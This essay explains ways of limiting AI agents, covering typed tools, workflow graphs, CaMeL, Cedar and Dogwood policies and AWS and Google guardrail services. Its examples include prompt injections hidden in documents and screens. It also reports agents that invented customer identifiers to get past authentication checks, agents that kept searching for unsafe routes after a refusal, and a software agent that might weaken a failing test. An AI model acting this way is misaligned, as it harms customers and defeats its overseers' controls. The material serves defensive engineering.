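Perseverance's planner schedules activities that its operators choose, and it doesn't have to deal with anyone trying to mislead it. An AI agent that handles a company's email receives open-ended requests and reads messages from strangers, who may try to mislead it. The language model behind the agent has no separate declarative model that engineers can examine, and it may respond differently to the same request. Engineers can't verify it the way JPL analysed its scheduler, but they can restrict the effects its choices can have.

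The restrictions have to work against both mistakes and attacks. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emails contracts to an outside vendor. The agent might attach a confidential file because it reasoned incorrectly, or because someone hid an instruction in a document it read, an attack known as prompt injection.

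An engineer would normally start by limiting the agent's tools, then restrict the order in which it can use them, control what it reads before it plans, and finally check each tool call against rules.

### Narrow, typed tool calls

An AI agent acts only through tool calls, so its list of tools limits what it can do. A company that wants an agent to give refunds could provide a tool that runs any shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system. There are about 10<sup>395</sup> possible commands of 200 characters. Since a shell can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can work out in every case what a command will do.

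The company could instead provide a tool called `issue_refund` that accepts an order number, a whole number of cents from 1 to 50,000, and one of four reasons. This allows 200,000 possible calls for any one order, and engineers can check the tool's code for all of them.

The fixed list of reasons also prevents a leak. If the reason were free text that the customer could read, a hijacked agent could include another customer's address in it.

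Types can't establish that a call is the right one. A 90-dollar refund for order 4417 is well formed even if the customer was asking about order 4471. Giving an agent narrow tools also achieves little if it still has a broad one. An agent without an email tool can still send data out if it can make arbitrary web requests.

### A fixed workflow graph

Engineers can also decide the order of the steps. In a workflow graph, each node is a step, and arrows show which steps may follow it. The language model does the work inside some of the steps and chooses between arrows, but it can't add any. A graph for refunds might look like this:

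1. The model reads the request and extracts the order number.
2. Ordinary code looks up the order.
3. The model decides whether the request qualifies. If not, the process ends with a refusal.
4. If the amount is above 50 dollars, a person approves or rejects it.
5. Ordinary code issues the refund.
6. The model writes a confirmation.

A model checker can treat every choice by the language model as possible, just as it let the switch in the earlier example break at any moment. It can then prove that no path reaches step 5 without step 2, and that no refund above 50 dollars goes out without approval. The search is small because six steps and three true-or-false facts (order found, approval given, refund sent) have at most 48 combinations. The proof depends on ordinary code comparing the refund with 50 dollars. If the language model made the comparison, the checker would have to include the possibility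 that the model got it wrong.

The graph is like a PLEXIL plan with a language model inside some of its nodes, and it handles only the requests its author foresaw. If a customer wants half the refund as a voucher and half on a different card, a person has to take over.

### Planning before reading untrusted data

Nobody can draw a graph for every request a general-purpose assistant might receive, so the assistant has to make its own plans. The order in which it plans and reads then matters a great deal, because if it reads the user's emails before it plans, anyone who sent one can influence the plan.

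Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What injected text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
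| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | The content of later calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format | The answer about the attacker's own document |
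| Dual model | One model uses tools but reads no untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and processes untrusted text | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action that the request has already led to |

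Suppose a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to email today's schedule to her manager. A calendar invitation with hidden instructions can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or make the agent send a second one, because the agent committed to sending one email to the manager before it opened the calendar.

Each pattern adds protection but makes the agent somewhat less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for specific applications and restricting each as far as its task allows.

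#### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) worked out the code-then-execute pattern most fully in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents a system called CaMeL. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. In simplified notation, the program for this task is:

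```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = extract(notes, "Bob's email address", type: email)
name     = extract(notes, "document Bob asked for", type: text)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(to: address, attachment: document)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model writes the program. It sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes or any other file.
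2. An interpreter runs the program. It accepts only a restricted subset of Python, and the program can affect the outside world only through the listed tools.
3. For each `extract` line, the interpreter gives the notes to another model, which has no tools. That model must return a value of the requested type. If the notes lack the information, it can report that fact but can't explain it in free text, since an explanation could carry an attacker's instructions back to the planning model.
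4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before a tool call that could do harm, the interpreter applies a security policy to the tags. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to change the document to `salaries.xlsx` and Bob's address to his own. The program still has the same five lines, so he can't add a step such as deleting a file. But both extracted values are now wrong, and planning in advance doesn't prevent that. The policy still blocks the email, because the attacker isn't among the people the spreadsheet's tag lists as allowed to read it.

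If the attacker changes only the name of the document, and Bob is allowed to read the salaries, the tags permit the email and Bob gets the wrong file even though CaMeL has followed its policy.

Information can also leak through the path a program takes. If a program emails a supplier only when the notes mention a merger, the supplier learns about the merger from the email's arrival, whatever the email contains. CaMeL has a strict mode for such cases, in which everything inside a conditional or loop inherits the tags of the data that controls it. This prevents more leaks but also blocks more harmless calls.

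#### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated email, messaging, banking and travel-booking accounts. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an unprotected agent solved 84 per cent, so the protection reduced the number of tasks solved by about a twelfth. The first version of the paper reported only 67 per cent for CaMeL, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the implementation and the underlying model. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) on the median task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

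CaMeL's design makes some tasks impossible. For example, AgentDojo includes a request to carry out the actions listed in a particular email. The planning model can't write a program for this task without reading the email, which could let the sender direct the agent. A person would decide how far to trust the sender, but CaMeL has no general way to do so.

The loss is larger when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write out all the branches in advance, such as what to do if a login window appears. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering, in which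 an attacker changes what is on the screen so that the agent follows a branch that is valid but wrong for the situation.

### Enforcing agent policies outside the model

An agent that can't plan everything in advance needs a check on each tool call as it happens. Like the safety monitor on EO-1, the check has to run outside the software it restricts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a run-time monitor that works out what state each proposed tool call would produce and lets the tool run only if a policy allows that state. If the monitor blocks the call, the agent receives a message explaining why.

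This protects the system regardless of how the model arrived at the call, as long as every call passes through the monitor and the policy is correct. CaMeL's policies are ordinary Python functions, so a tool may not be able to analyse them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed a language called Cedar to make such analysis possible.

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action, the resource the action affects, and other details such as an amount. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does, so it denies every request when there are no policies.

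The Cedar policy language has no loops or recursion, and policy authors can't define functions that add them, so every policy is a finite expression that always finishes evaluating. An analyser can also translate each policy into a logical formula with exactly the same meaning. In *Cedar* (2024), Cutler and colleagues explain that they balanced the language's features to keep this translation possible, and that they proved important properties of the design with the proof assistant Lean.

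AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, sends tool calls through a gateway that applies these policies. Amazon claims the check takes milliseconds. AWS says it uses Cedar because the approach scales only if people find it easier to reason about the policies than about the agent's behaviour. The same reason could equally apply to a spacecraft's flight rules.

#### A refund rule and its proof

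Suppose a company allows refunds up to the value of the order and never above 200 dollars. With amounts in cents, the rule in Cedar is:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount <= resource.value &&
  context.amount <= 20000
};
```

The engineer wants to know whether the rule permits any refund above 200 dollars. Let *x* be the refund amount and *v* the value of the order, both in cents. The analyser translates the rule into a formula that is true for a refund request from this agent exactly when *x* ≤ *v* and *x* ≤ 20,000. It then adds the condition *x* > 20,000, which the engineer hopes no permitted refund can meet, and passes both to a logic solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

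Whatever the value of *v*, *x* cannot be both greater than 20,000 and at most 20,000, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This result covers every order and amount, although the solver tried none of them individually.

Now suppose someone writes the two limits as separate "permit" policies, one for refunds up to the order value and one for refunds up to 200 dollars. Cedar requires only one applicable permit, so the "and" between the limits becomes "or". The formula is now (*x* ≤ *v* or *x* ≤ 20,000) and *x* > 20,000. The last condition rules out *x* ≤ 20,000, so the solver has to satisfy *x* ≤ *v*, which it can do with *x* = *v* = 20,001. It reports this as a counterexample, a refund of 200.01 dollars on an order of the same value.

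| How the author writes the rule | Can a permitted refund exceed 200 dollars? | Can it exceed the order value? |
|---|---|---|
| One permit with both limits | No | No |
| Two permits with one limit each | Yes, 200.01 dollars on an order of 200.01 | Yes, 150 dollars on an order of 20 |
| A permit up to the order value and a forbid above 200 dollars | No | No |

A policy that permits nothing would also pass both tests, just as an empty plan breaks no flight rules, so the engineer should also check that the policy permits every refund the company wants to allow. This check would catch a mistake in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, where the stated requirement is "$500 or less" but the code beneath it requires an amount below 500. A solver would return a refund of exactly $500 as the counterexample.

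Another trap is that Cedar ignores any policy that refers to missing information. Ignoring a permit is safe, but ignoring a forbid may let through a call that should have been blocked. Cedar can catch most of these mistakes before the policies are in use by checking the policies against a schema, which lists the fields that each request must contain.

The two limits in the refund rule also differ in strength. The tool pays out the same amount that the policy checks, so the 200-dollar limit holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The order-value limit is reliable only if the order value comes from the company's own records. In AgentCore, the resource is the gateway, not an order, and policies check the arguments that the agent supplies. If the order value were one of those arguments, a hijacked agent could enter 200 dollars for a 15-dollar order.

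#### Rules about several calls

Suppose the agent issues two 150-dollar refunds on the same 180-dollar order. Cedar permits both calls because it evaluates each request separately, so the customer receives 300 dollars.

AWS released another language, Dogwood, for rules of this kind. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that conditions in Dogwood can depend on the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. A rule can require that an event happened within a certain period, and it can also count events or add up amounts. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood.

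The addition has drawbacks that fit Brachman and Levesque's trade-off. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support conditions about history, so it can't run the proof in the refund example on a set of policies that uses them. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Evaluation can also take longer as the history grows.

Rules that depend on an agent's history are also harder to write correctly. In an AWS example, an agent may transfer at most 5,000 dollars in total, and it requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at almost the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. InfoQ points out that the two policies differ by a single word. The first policy has the same kind of timing fault that stopped the Remote Agent, but here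 the fault is in the rule meant to provide the protection.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule in AgentCore can use only the history of one session, a group of calls that share an identifier. A rule that adds up refunds therefore goes back to zero if a customer's second request starts a new session.

The company could keep the analysis by storing the running total elsewhere. Suppose its order system records *r*, the amount already refunded on an order, and supplies it with each request. A plain Cedar rule can then require *r* + *x* ≤ *v*. The total starts at zero and every permitted refund leaves it at or below *v*, so it never exceeds *v*. Cedar's analyser can check the rule, but the order system must update *r* before it considers another refund on the same order. Keeping *r* up to date is the difficult part, but it takes only a small piece of ordinary code, which engineers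 can verify once.

#### Making sure that every call reaches the policy

A policy can block only the actions that pass through it. Routing every action through the policy is easy for an agent that uses a few company tools, but harder for a coding assistant, which runs shell commands and programs it has written itself. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source AWS tool for this problem, available as a developer preview for Macs with Apple's own processors. The operating system confines the agent, whose shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each go through a separate checkpoint. All four checkpoints query a Dogwood engine and write to one shared history.

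A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether it read the file with a shell command or a Python program. Another might allow the agent to publish code only after its tests have passed. For certain passwords, the agent holds only placeholders, which the network checkpoint replaces with the real values as a request leaves.

Files that the user lets the agent access directly are an exception. The operating system controls access to them, but reading one is not recorded in the history, so the rule about customer files would not apply. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, also acknowledges that the design requires users to trust more code than simpler sandboxes do, including complicated interpreters. He notes that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

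### AWS Greenlight

Writing the rules is probably the hardest part for a company, since its policies are spread over manuals, contracts and the habits of its staff. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service meant to address this. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the service denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts rules from documents and records that the team selects. Automated reasoning, the kind of analysis in the refund example, then checks for conflicting rules and for ways to reach resources outside the approved access.

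Millward (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the danger may lie in a combination of permissions. An agent that is allowed to read customer files and post to a public forum could leak the files, although each permission looks harmless by itself. Before accepting a new rule, a team can check which recorded calls the rule would have blocked and count the mistaken refusals, at least for the kinds of work the agent has already done.

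Greenlight places approved rules in AgentCore's gateway or in Strands Box. AgentCore's policies are written in Dogwood, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and Strands Box also uses a Dogwood engine. The guide doesn't mention Greenlight, but Greenlight's rules presumably end up in Dogwood or in the part of Dogwood that is also valid Cedar. Dogwood had no automated analysis for conditions about history when AWS released it in late July 2026, so either Greenlight's proofs leave out such conditions or AWS has since found a way to analyse them.

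ITWeb quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as claiming that the service's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, his colleague Bice makes the narrower claim that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Bice's claim is the defensible one, because a language model drafts the rules from ordinary prose and can misread a manual before any proof begins.

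Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step leaves a success rate of about 35 per cent over 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the figure is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. But Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop the agent from refunding an allowed amount to the wrong customer.

AWS's announcement described drafting rules in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to estimate the full cost of turning a company's policies into rules. Legal and finance departments may disagree over the rules, and Greenlight can expose the conflict but can't settle it. Companies including Delta Air Lines planned to use the service, but AWS has published no measurements of how often it stops a harmful call or blocks a useful one.

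### Google's semantic governance policies

Many rules are hard to express in Cedar. "Don't delete anything the user didn't ask you to delete" is clear to a person, but it depends on what the user meant. In November 2026, Google released a preview of semantic governance policies, which leave such judgements to a language model. According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, the model compares each proposed call with the company's plain-language rules and with the user's request, and the call has to pass both comparisons.

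In Google's example, a finance department's agent has a rule that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company email addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. Later the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. No rule covers deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it.

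A solver can't prove anything about these policies, because they have no fixed meaning apart from the judge's decisions. Google warns that verdicts "may vary" and recommends trying the policies without enforcement first and keeping other controls. The judge also doesn't evaluate responses that the agent's model streams. It bases its decisions on the conversation, so hidden instructions there might mislead it as well as the agent.

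A company can combine the two approaches. A Cedar rule can set hard limits, such as a $200 maximum for refunds, and a judging model can look for suspicious calls within those limits. If the judge can only refuse calls, its mistakes may block useful work but can't permit anything that Cedar forbids.

### Proofs with uncertain inputs

Even exact rules may depend on uncertain information. AgentCore's policies can use scores from a separate program that estimates, for example, how likely a message is to be an attack. Such scores are usually converted to true or false using a threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent is about to send text to an outside service, and the text depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first a 45 per cent chance of being confidential and the second a 25 per cent chance. With a threshold of 50 per cent,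 both count as not confidential, and the agent sends the text.

The chance that at least one message is confidential depends on how the two are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59 per cent. If the second message is confidential only when the first is too, it is 45 per cent. If they are never confidential together, it is 45 + 25 = 70 per cent. Since the monitor has no information about which case applies, a safe method has to use 70 per cent, which is above the threshold, and block the call. If the true figure is 45 per cent, the monitor has blocked a call it should have allowed.

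Finding the exact worst case takes a lot of computation because it needs a variable for every combination of facts, and 30 uncertain facts have more than a billion combinations (2<sup>30</sup>). Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose a method that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts, and 30 facts form just 435 pairs. They prove that the result is never lower than the true worst case, so the approximation can cause extra refusals but can't understate the risk. Engineers who know that two errors are independent, or tend to occur together, can add that information to get a tighter bound.

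The probabilities come from tests. If a tool that removes personal data makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that uses it on ten files then has up to a 10 per cent chance of leaking something.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their method on agents that work through a computer's command line, tracking how sensitive data spread as the agents copied and changed files. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods, with little computation. But the guarantee assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. That assumption is doubtful when an attacker can reword a document until the classifier misses it, and they leave it to other research to determine when the assumption holds.

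#### Skills with declared capabilities

Agents increasingly load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of work. A skill for filing expenses might declare that it reads one folder and contacts one web address. An analyser can try to prove that the code stays within this declaration by listing every file and address the code could use. If the code builds an address from data it receives while running, a cautious analyser must treat the code as able to contact any address, and so reject the skill. By Rice's theorem, an analyser that accepts no dangerous program must also reject some harmless ones.

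The proof doesn't cover the skill's written instructions, which could lead the model to misuse another tool. A sandbox can limit both the code and the instructions by allowing access only to the declared folder and address while the skill is in use. Engineers can check the sandbox once instead of analysing every skill, but a skill that needs access to anything undeclared will fail in the middle of a task.

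### What happens after a refusal

Engineers need to measure how much useful work the agent can still do under the limits, as well as how many dangerous calls the limits block. Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. An agent scores zero if it refuses every task or if it breaks a rule in every task it completes.

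A monitor can block most unsafe actions while the agent still completes few tasks safely. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because when an action was refused they found another unsafe route. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent, leaving more than a third. Each result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

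CaMeL's 77 per cent is far higher, but the benchmarks, models and rules all differ. Part of the difference may come from when each system plans. CaMeL fixes the sequence of calls before it reads untrusted data, whereas an agent that replans after every refusal can keep searching for gaps in the rules. Naming the broken rule in the refusal message helps a normal agent recover, but it also helps a hijacked agent evade that rule.

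Refusals can also leave work half done. In the Simplex architecture, a verified controller takes over when the monitor rejects a command, but most agent monitors only block the call. If an agent cancels an order and the gateway then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. When the plan exists in advance, engineers can reduce this risk by checking all of it before the first step runs. They can also put the steps most likely to be refused before those that can't be undone.

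## Judging whether a limited AI agent could be certified

A reviewer can take a list of properties, such as "no refund exceeds 200 dollars", and decide whether the evidence for each is good enough to let an AI agent run unsupervised. Nobody can certify an agent as safe in general. Perseverance's planner likewise had review board approval only for scheduling activities within its operators' limits.

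Six questions cover most of this work. Their order matters, because strict enforcement is useless if nobody can say what the rule should be.

### Six questions for a reviewer

#### Can someone state the harm as a rule on actions?

The rule "Never give a customer harmful advice" fails because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar rule for a chatbot. "Never refund more than 200 dollars" passes because the amount is an argument of the tool call.

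When a harm is vaguely defined, a company can sometimes use a rule that software can check as a proxy, such as "never mention a dose of medicine". The rule will block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones, so the board can certify only that the agent obeys the rule.

#### Is the set of actions closed?

An agent fails if one of its tools can restore an ability that the designers left out. Suppose a support agent can't pay out more than 200 dollars, but someone adds a tool that runs scripts so the agent can draw charts. If those scripts can reach the payment service, the limit no longer holds. A free-text email tool can cause trouble without running any code, because the agent could promise a customer 5,000 dollars. An email tool passes if it accepts only a choice of five templates, an order number and an amount.

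In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) treat the language model as an untrusted code generator and advise operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. For each effect the agent is meant to be unable to produce, a reviewer can therefore ask whether an attacker who chose all the agent's calls could produce it. An agent with a shell can pass this test for some effects. For example, if the shell runs in a secure sandbox with no network connection, no command can send data to a stranger.

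#### Who wrote the rules, and did anyone validate them?

A team fails if it had a language model translate a staff handbook into rules and accepted them because a solver found no conflicts. For open-ended domains, Dantas and colleagues found no study where the share of such translations with the wrong meaning was below 10 per cent. Letting the model ask clarifying questions reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

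A team passes if the people who handle refunds first write down cases with the correct decisions, including awkward ones such as a second refund on the same order. Someone else then writes the rule, and the team compares the rule's results with those cases and with last year's refunds.

#### Is enforcement outside the model?

An instruction in the model's prompt fails the test, and so does asking the model to review its own plan. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also generate a justification for it. A gateway passes if only it has the password for the payment service, because the agent then cannot issue a refund that the gateway has rejected.

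Filters that use machine learning are outside the agent's model but can still make errors. Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90 per cent, to 1.75 per cent. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts at that success rate, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 83 per cent. Such a filter is useful, but it can't support a claim that something never happens.

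#### Is there a safe fallback?

An agent that moves customer records to a new database fails if a refusal halfway through would leave the records split between two systems and nobody has tested a way to restore them. A refund agent passes if every refusal sends the request to a staff member before any money moves.

Some fallbacks depend on early warning. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates how likely a violation is. In driving scenarios, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. That might be long enough for a person to take over a car, but not to work out the state of a half-finished database migration.

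#### Is refusing the task acceptable?

Even if stopping leaves everything in order, someone may need the task done. An agent that takes reports of gas leaks fails if it turns away unclear reports, because a real leak could go unattended. The refund agent passes, since the customer only has to wait for a person. The company still needs enough staff to handle the requests the agent refuses. If it receives 1,000 requests a day, refusing 3 per cent leaves staff with 30 cases, while refusing 40 per cent leaves them with 400, which they may start approving unread.

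### A refund agent and a software agent

Suppose a company uses two AI agents. One handles refunds and has four tools, which look up an order, issue a refund, send a template message and pass a request to staff. The other fixes bugs in the company's online shop. It reads code, runs shell commands, installs libraries and submits changes.

| Question | Refund agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a rule on actions | Yes, for amounts and recipients | Only for access to files, networks and passwords |
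| Closed set of actions | Yes | No, because it can write and run any program |
| Validated rules | Yes, against past refunds | Yes for access, but "good code" has no complete rule |
| Enforcement outside the model | Gateway | Sandbox, for access only |
| Safe fallback | Staff take over | Discard the change, if nobody has released it |
| Acceptable refusal | Yes | Usually |

A review board could certify the refund agent for these properties:

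- No refund exceeds 200 dollars.
- The refunds on an order never add up to more than its value.
- The refunds in one day never add up to more than 20,000 dollars.
- Messages contain only template text, an order number and an amount.

The earlier solver proof covers the first, and the running total in the order system covers the second. The third needs a similar daily total, and the fourth needs a check of the message tool. All these arguments allow for the language model making any call at any time, so they hold even if an attacker controls it. If everything else goes wrong, the daily limit still means the agent can pay out at most 20,000 dollars a day until someone notices.

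The proofs don't rely on any assumptions about the model, so the company can replace it without repeating them. It must repeat them when someone changes a tool, a rule or the order system, but this can be quick. AgentProof, a checker that Dantas and colleagues review, handles fixed workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second.

The sandbox provides real guarantees for the software agent too. A board could certify that the agent can't read customer data, change files outside its own copy of the code or release a change without a person's approval. But the agent's product is another program, which will later run in the shop with access to the customer data and payments that the agent never had. The limits on the agent don't carry over to that program. Several properties therefore remain uncovered:

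- The change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.
- It doesn't introduce a security hole.
- The agent didn't simply weaken the test that exposed the bug.
- Any library it added is trustworthy.
- Its description of the change is accurate.

Despite Rice's theorem, it may be possible to prove that a particular program is correct. Dantas and colleagues describe research in which language models write programs in Dafny, a language that lets the author state what the code must do. A verifier checks the code against that statement. On one benchmark, 86 per cent of the proofs produced by a tool called DafnyPro were correct. Failures waste time but don't make the code less safe, because the verifier rejects faulty proofs. This approach could suit a function that calculates sales tax, but not a request to make the checkout page easier to use.

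In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes conventional software, which executes a policy that people specified beforehand, from open-ended agents built on language models, which generate a course of action after they receive a goal. Foster puts autonomous spacecraft in the conventional group because they follow mission plans with predefined branches. The Remote Agent didn't follow such plans, but its engineers had supplied a model of the spacecraft that reviewers could examine. The software agent's designers don't supply a comparable model of each task.

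Task length is another obstacle. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, according to Dantas and colleagues, and long software tasks still cannot be checked exhaustively.

### What a proof about permitted calls leaves out

The refund agent can lose the company money without violating any certified property. If it issues 1,000 refunds a day and 1 per cent of them are mistakes that average 60 dollars, the company loses 600 dollars a day.

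In the customer-transaction study mentioned earlier, agents often invented customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. An invented identifier may belong to a real person, so a rule that checks only its format can permit the wrong action. The gateway has to compare the identifier with the identity of the customer who made the request.

Testing can estimate how often permitted actions are wrong. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little optimistic, because the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. They also warn that the result may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. Similarly, tests on last year's refund requests don't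 include the tricks that fraudsters will try once they know an agent makes the decisions.

Rules about calls also miss harmful content in a permitted message. If the company replaces the templates with free text to make replies friendlier, the gateway can still restrict who receives them, but it can't reliably tell a sincere apology from a false promise.

Several permitted calls can also cause harm together, even if different agents make them. Suppose one agent may change a delivery address and another may replace a lost parcel. A thief with access to a customer's account asks the first for a new address and the second for a replacement, and receives the goods even though both agents obeyed their own rules. Dantas and colleagues note that checking agents separately can't reveal such interactions. The company could ban replacements for a week after an address change, but someone would first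 have to think of this combination.

### Agents written in belief-desire-intention languages

Engineers can also have another program, such as a belief-desire-intention agent, make the decisions instead of the language model. This kind of agent stores its beliefs about the world, its long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions) as logical statements. It uses them to choose among plans that people have usually written in advance. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes using such an agent for the main decisions of robots in places such as nuclear sites, and restricting machine learning to narrower functions, such as classifying images.

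The case for this design is that a tool can exhaustively check the agent's decisions. GWENDOLEN, one language for writing such agents, has its own model checker, AJPF. An engineer could use it to check, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its destination. AJPF examines the same program that will run on the robot, which avoids the rewriting by hand that researchers had to do to check the Remote Agent's executive.

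Proving that an agent acts correctly on its beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs are true. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep a set distance from the drums. A model checker could prove that the rover never chooses a route it believes is too close, but the rover may still go too close if its sensors measure the distance wrongly.

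The design would also let an inspector ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The agent would evaluate the instruction without moving and report which rule prevents it. Luckcuck and colleagues left building the full architecture for future work.

This approach would suit the refund agent. A language model could turn the customer's message into a few beliefs, such as "the parcel arrived damaged", and a short GWENDOLEN program could decide what to do. The software agent would benefit much less, because someone would have to write a plan for each kind of bug in advance.

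### How aviation treats learned components

Aviation regulators face a similar problem with components that learn from data, such as a neural network that recognises runways in camera images. Conventional standards link each requirement to the code that implements it, but no line of code in the network corresponds to "recognise a runway in fog". Engineers can't trace the network's behaviour to individual requirements even if it has stopped learning and gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. So although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a working group on AI standards, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, that isn't always the main difficulty.

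EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications would first support AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and possibly in others later. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each domain's regulations.

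In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. It still referred to NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, and to a "Proposed Issue 03" of its AI guidance. The approach requires applicants to define the operating conditions for each learned component, much as JPL had to define an envelope for Perseverance's planner.

The industry standard was also still a draft at last report. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce it as ARP6983 and ED-324. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's working-group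 page gives 31 December 2026. A manufacturer should check the standard's status before relying on it.

These documents are still drafts, so they don't yet give manufacturers an accepted method for any use. A manufacturer can still propose its own method, as it can for conventional software. This is more realistic for a network that recognises runways than for a general-purpose agent, because engineers can list the relevant runways, weather and camera angles, but nobody can draw up such a list for an agent that accepts any request.

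### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees for far more capable systems than a refund agent. Their approach uses a world model to describe the effects of the AI's output and a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. When a full proof is impossible, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

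The refund gateway is a small example. Its world model includes the fact that the payment service pays exactly the amount in the call. Its specification is the 200-dollar limit, and its verifier is the solver. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and plain-language rules that another AI interprets, like Google's semantic policies, are at level 2. A level 7 specification would capture everything people might want in every situation.

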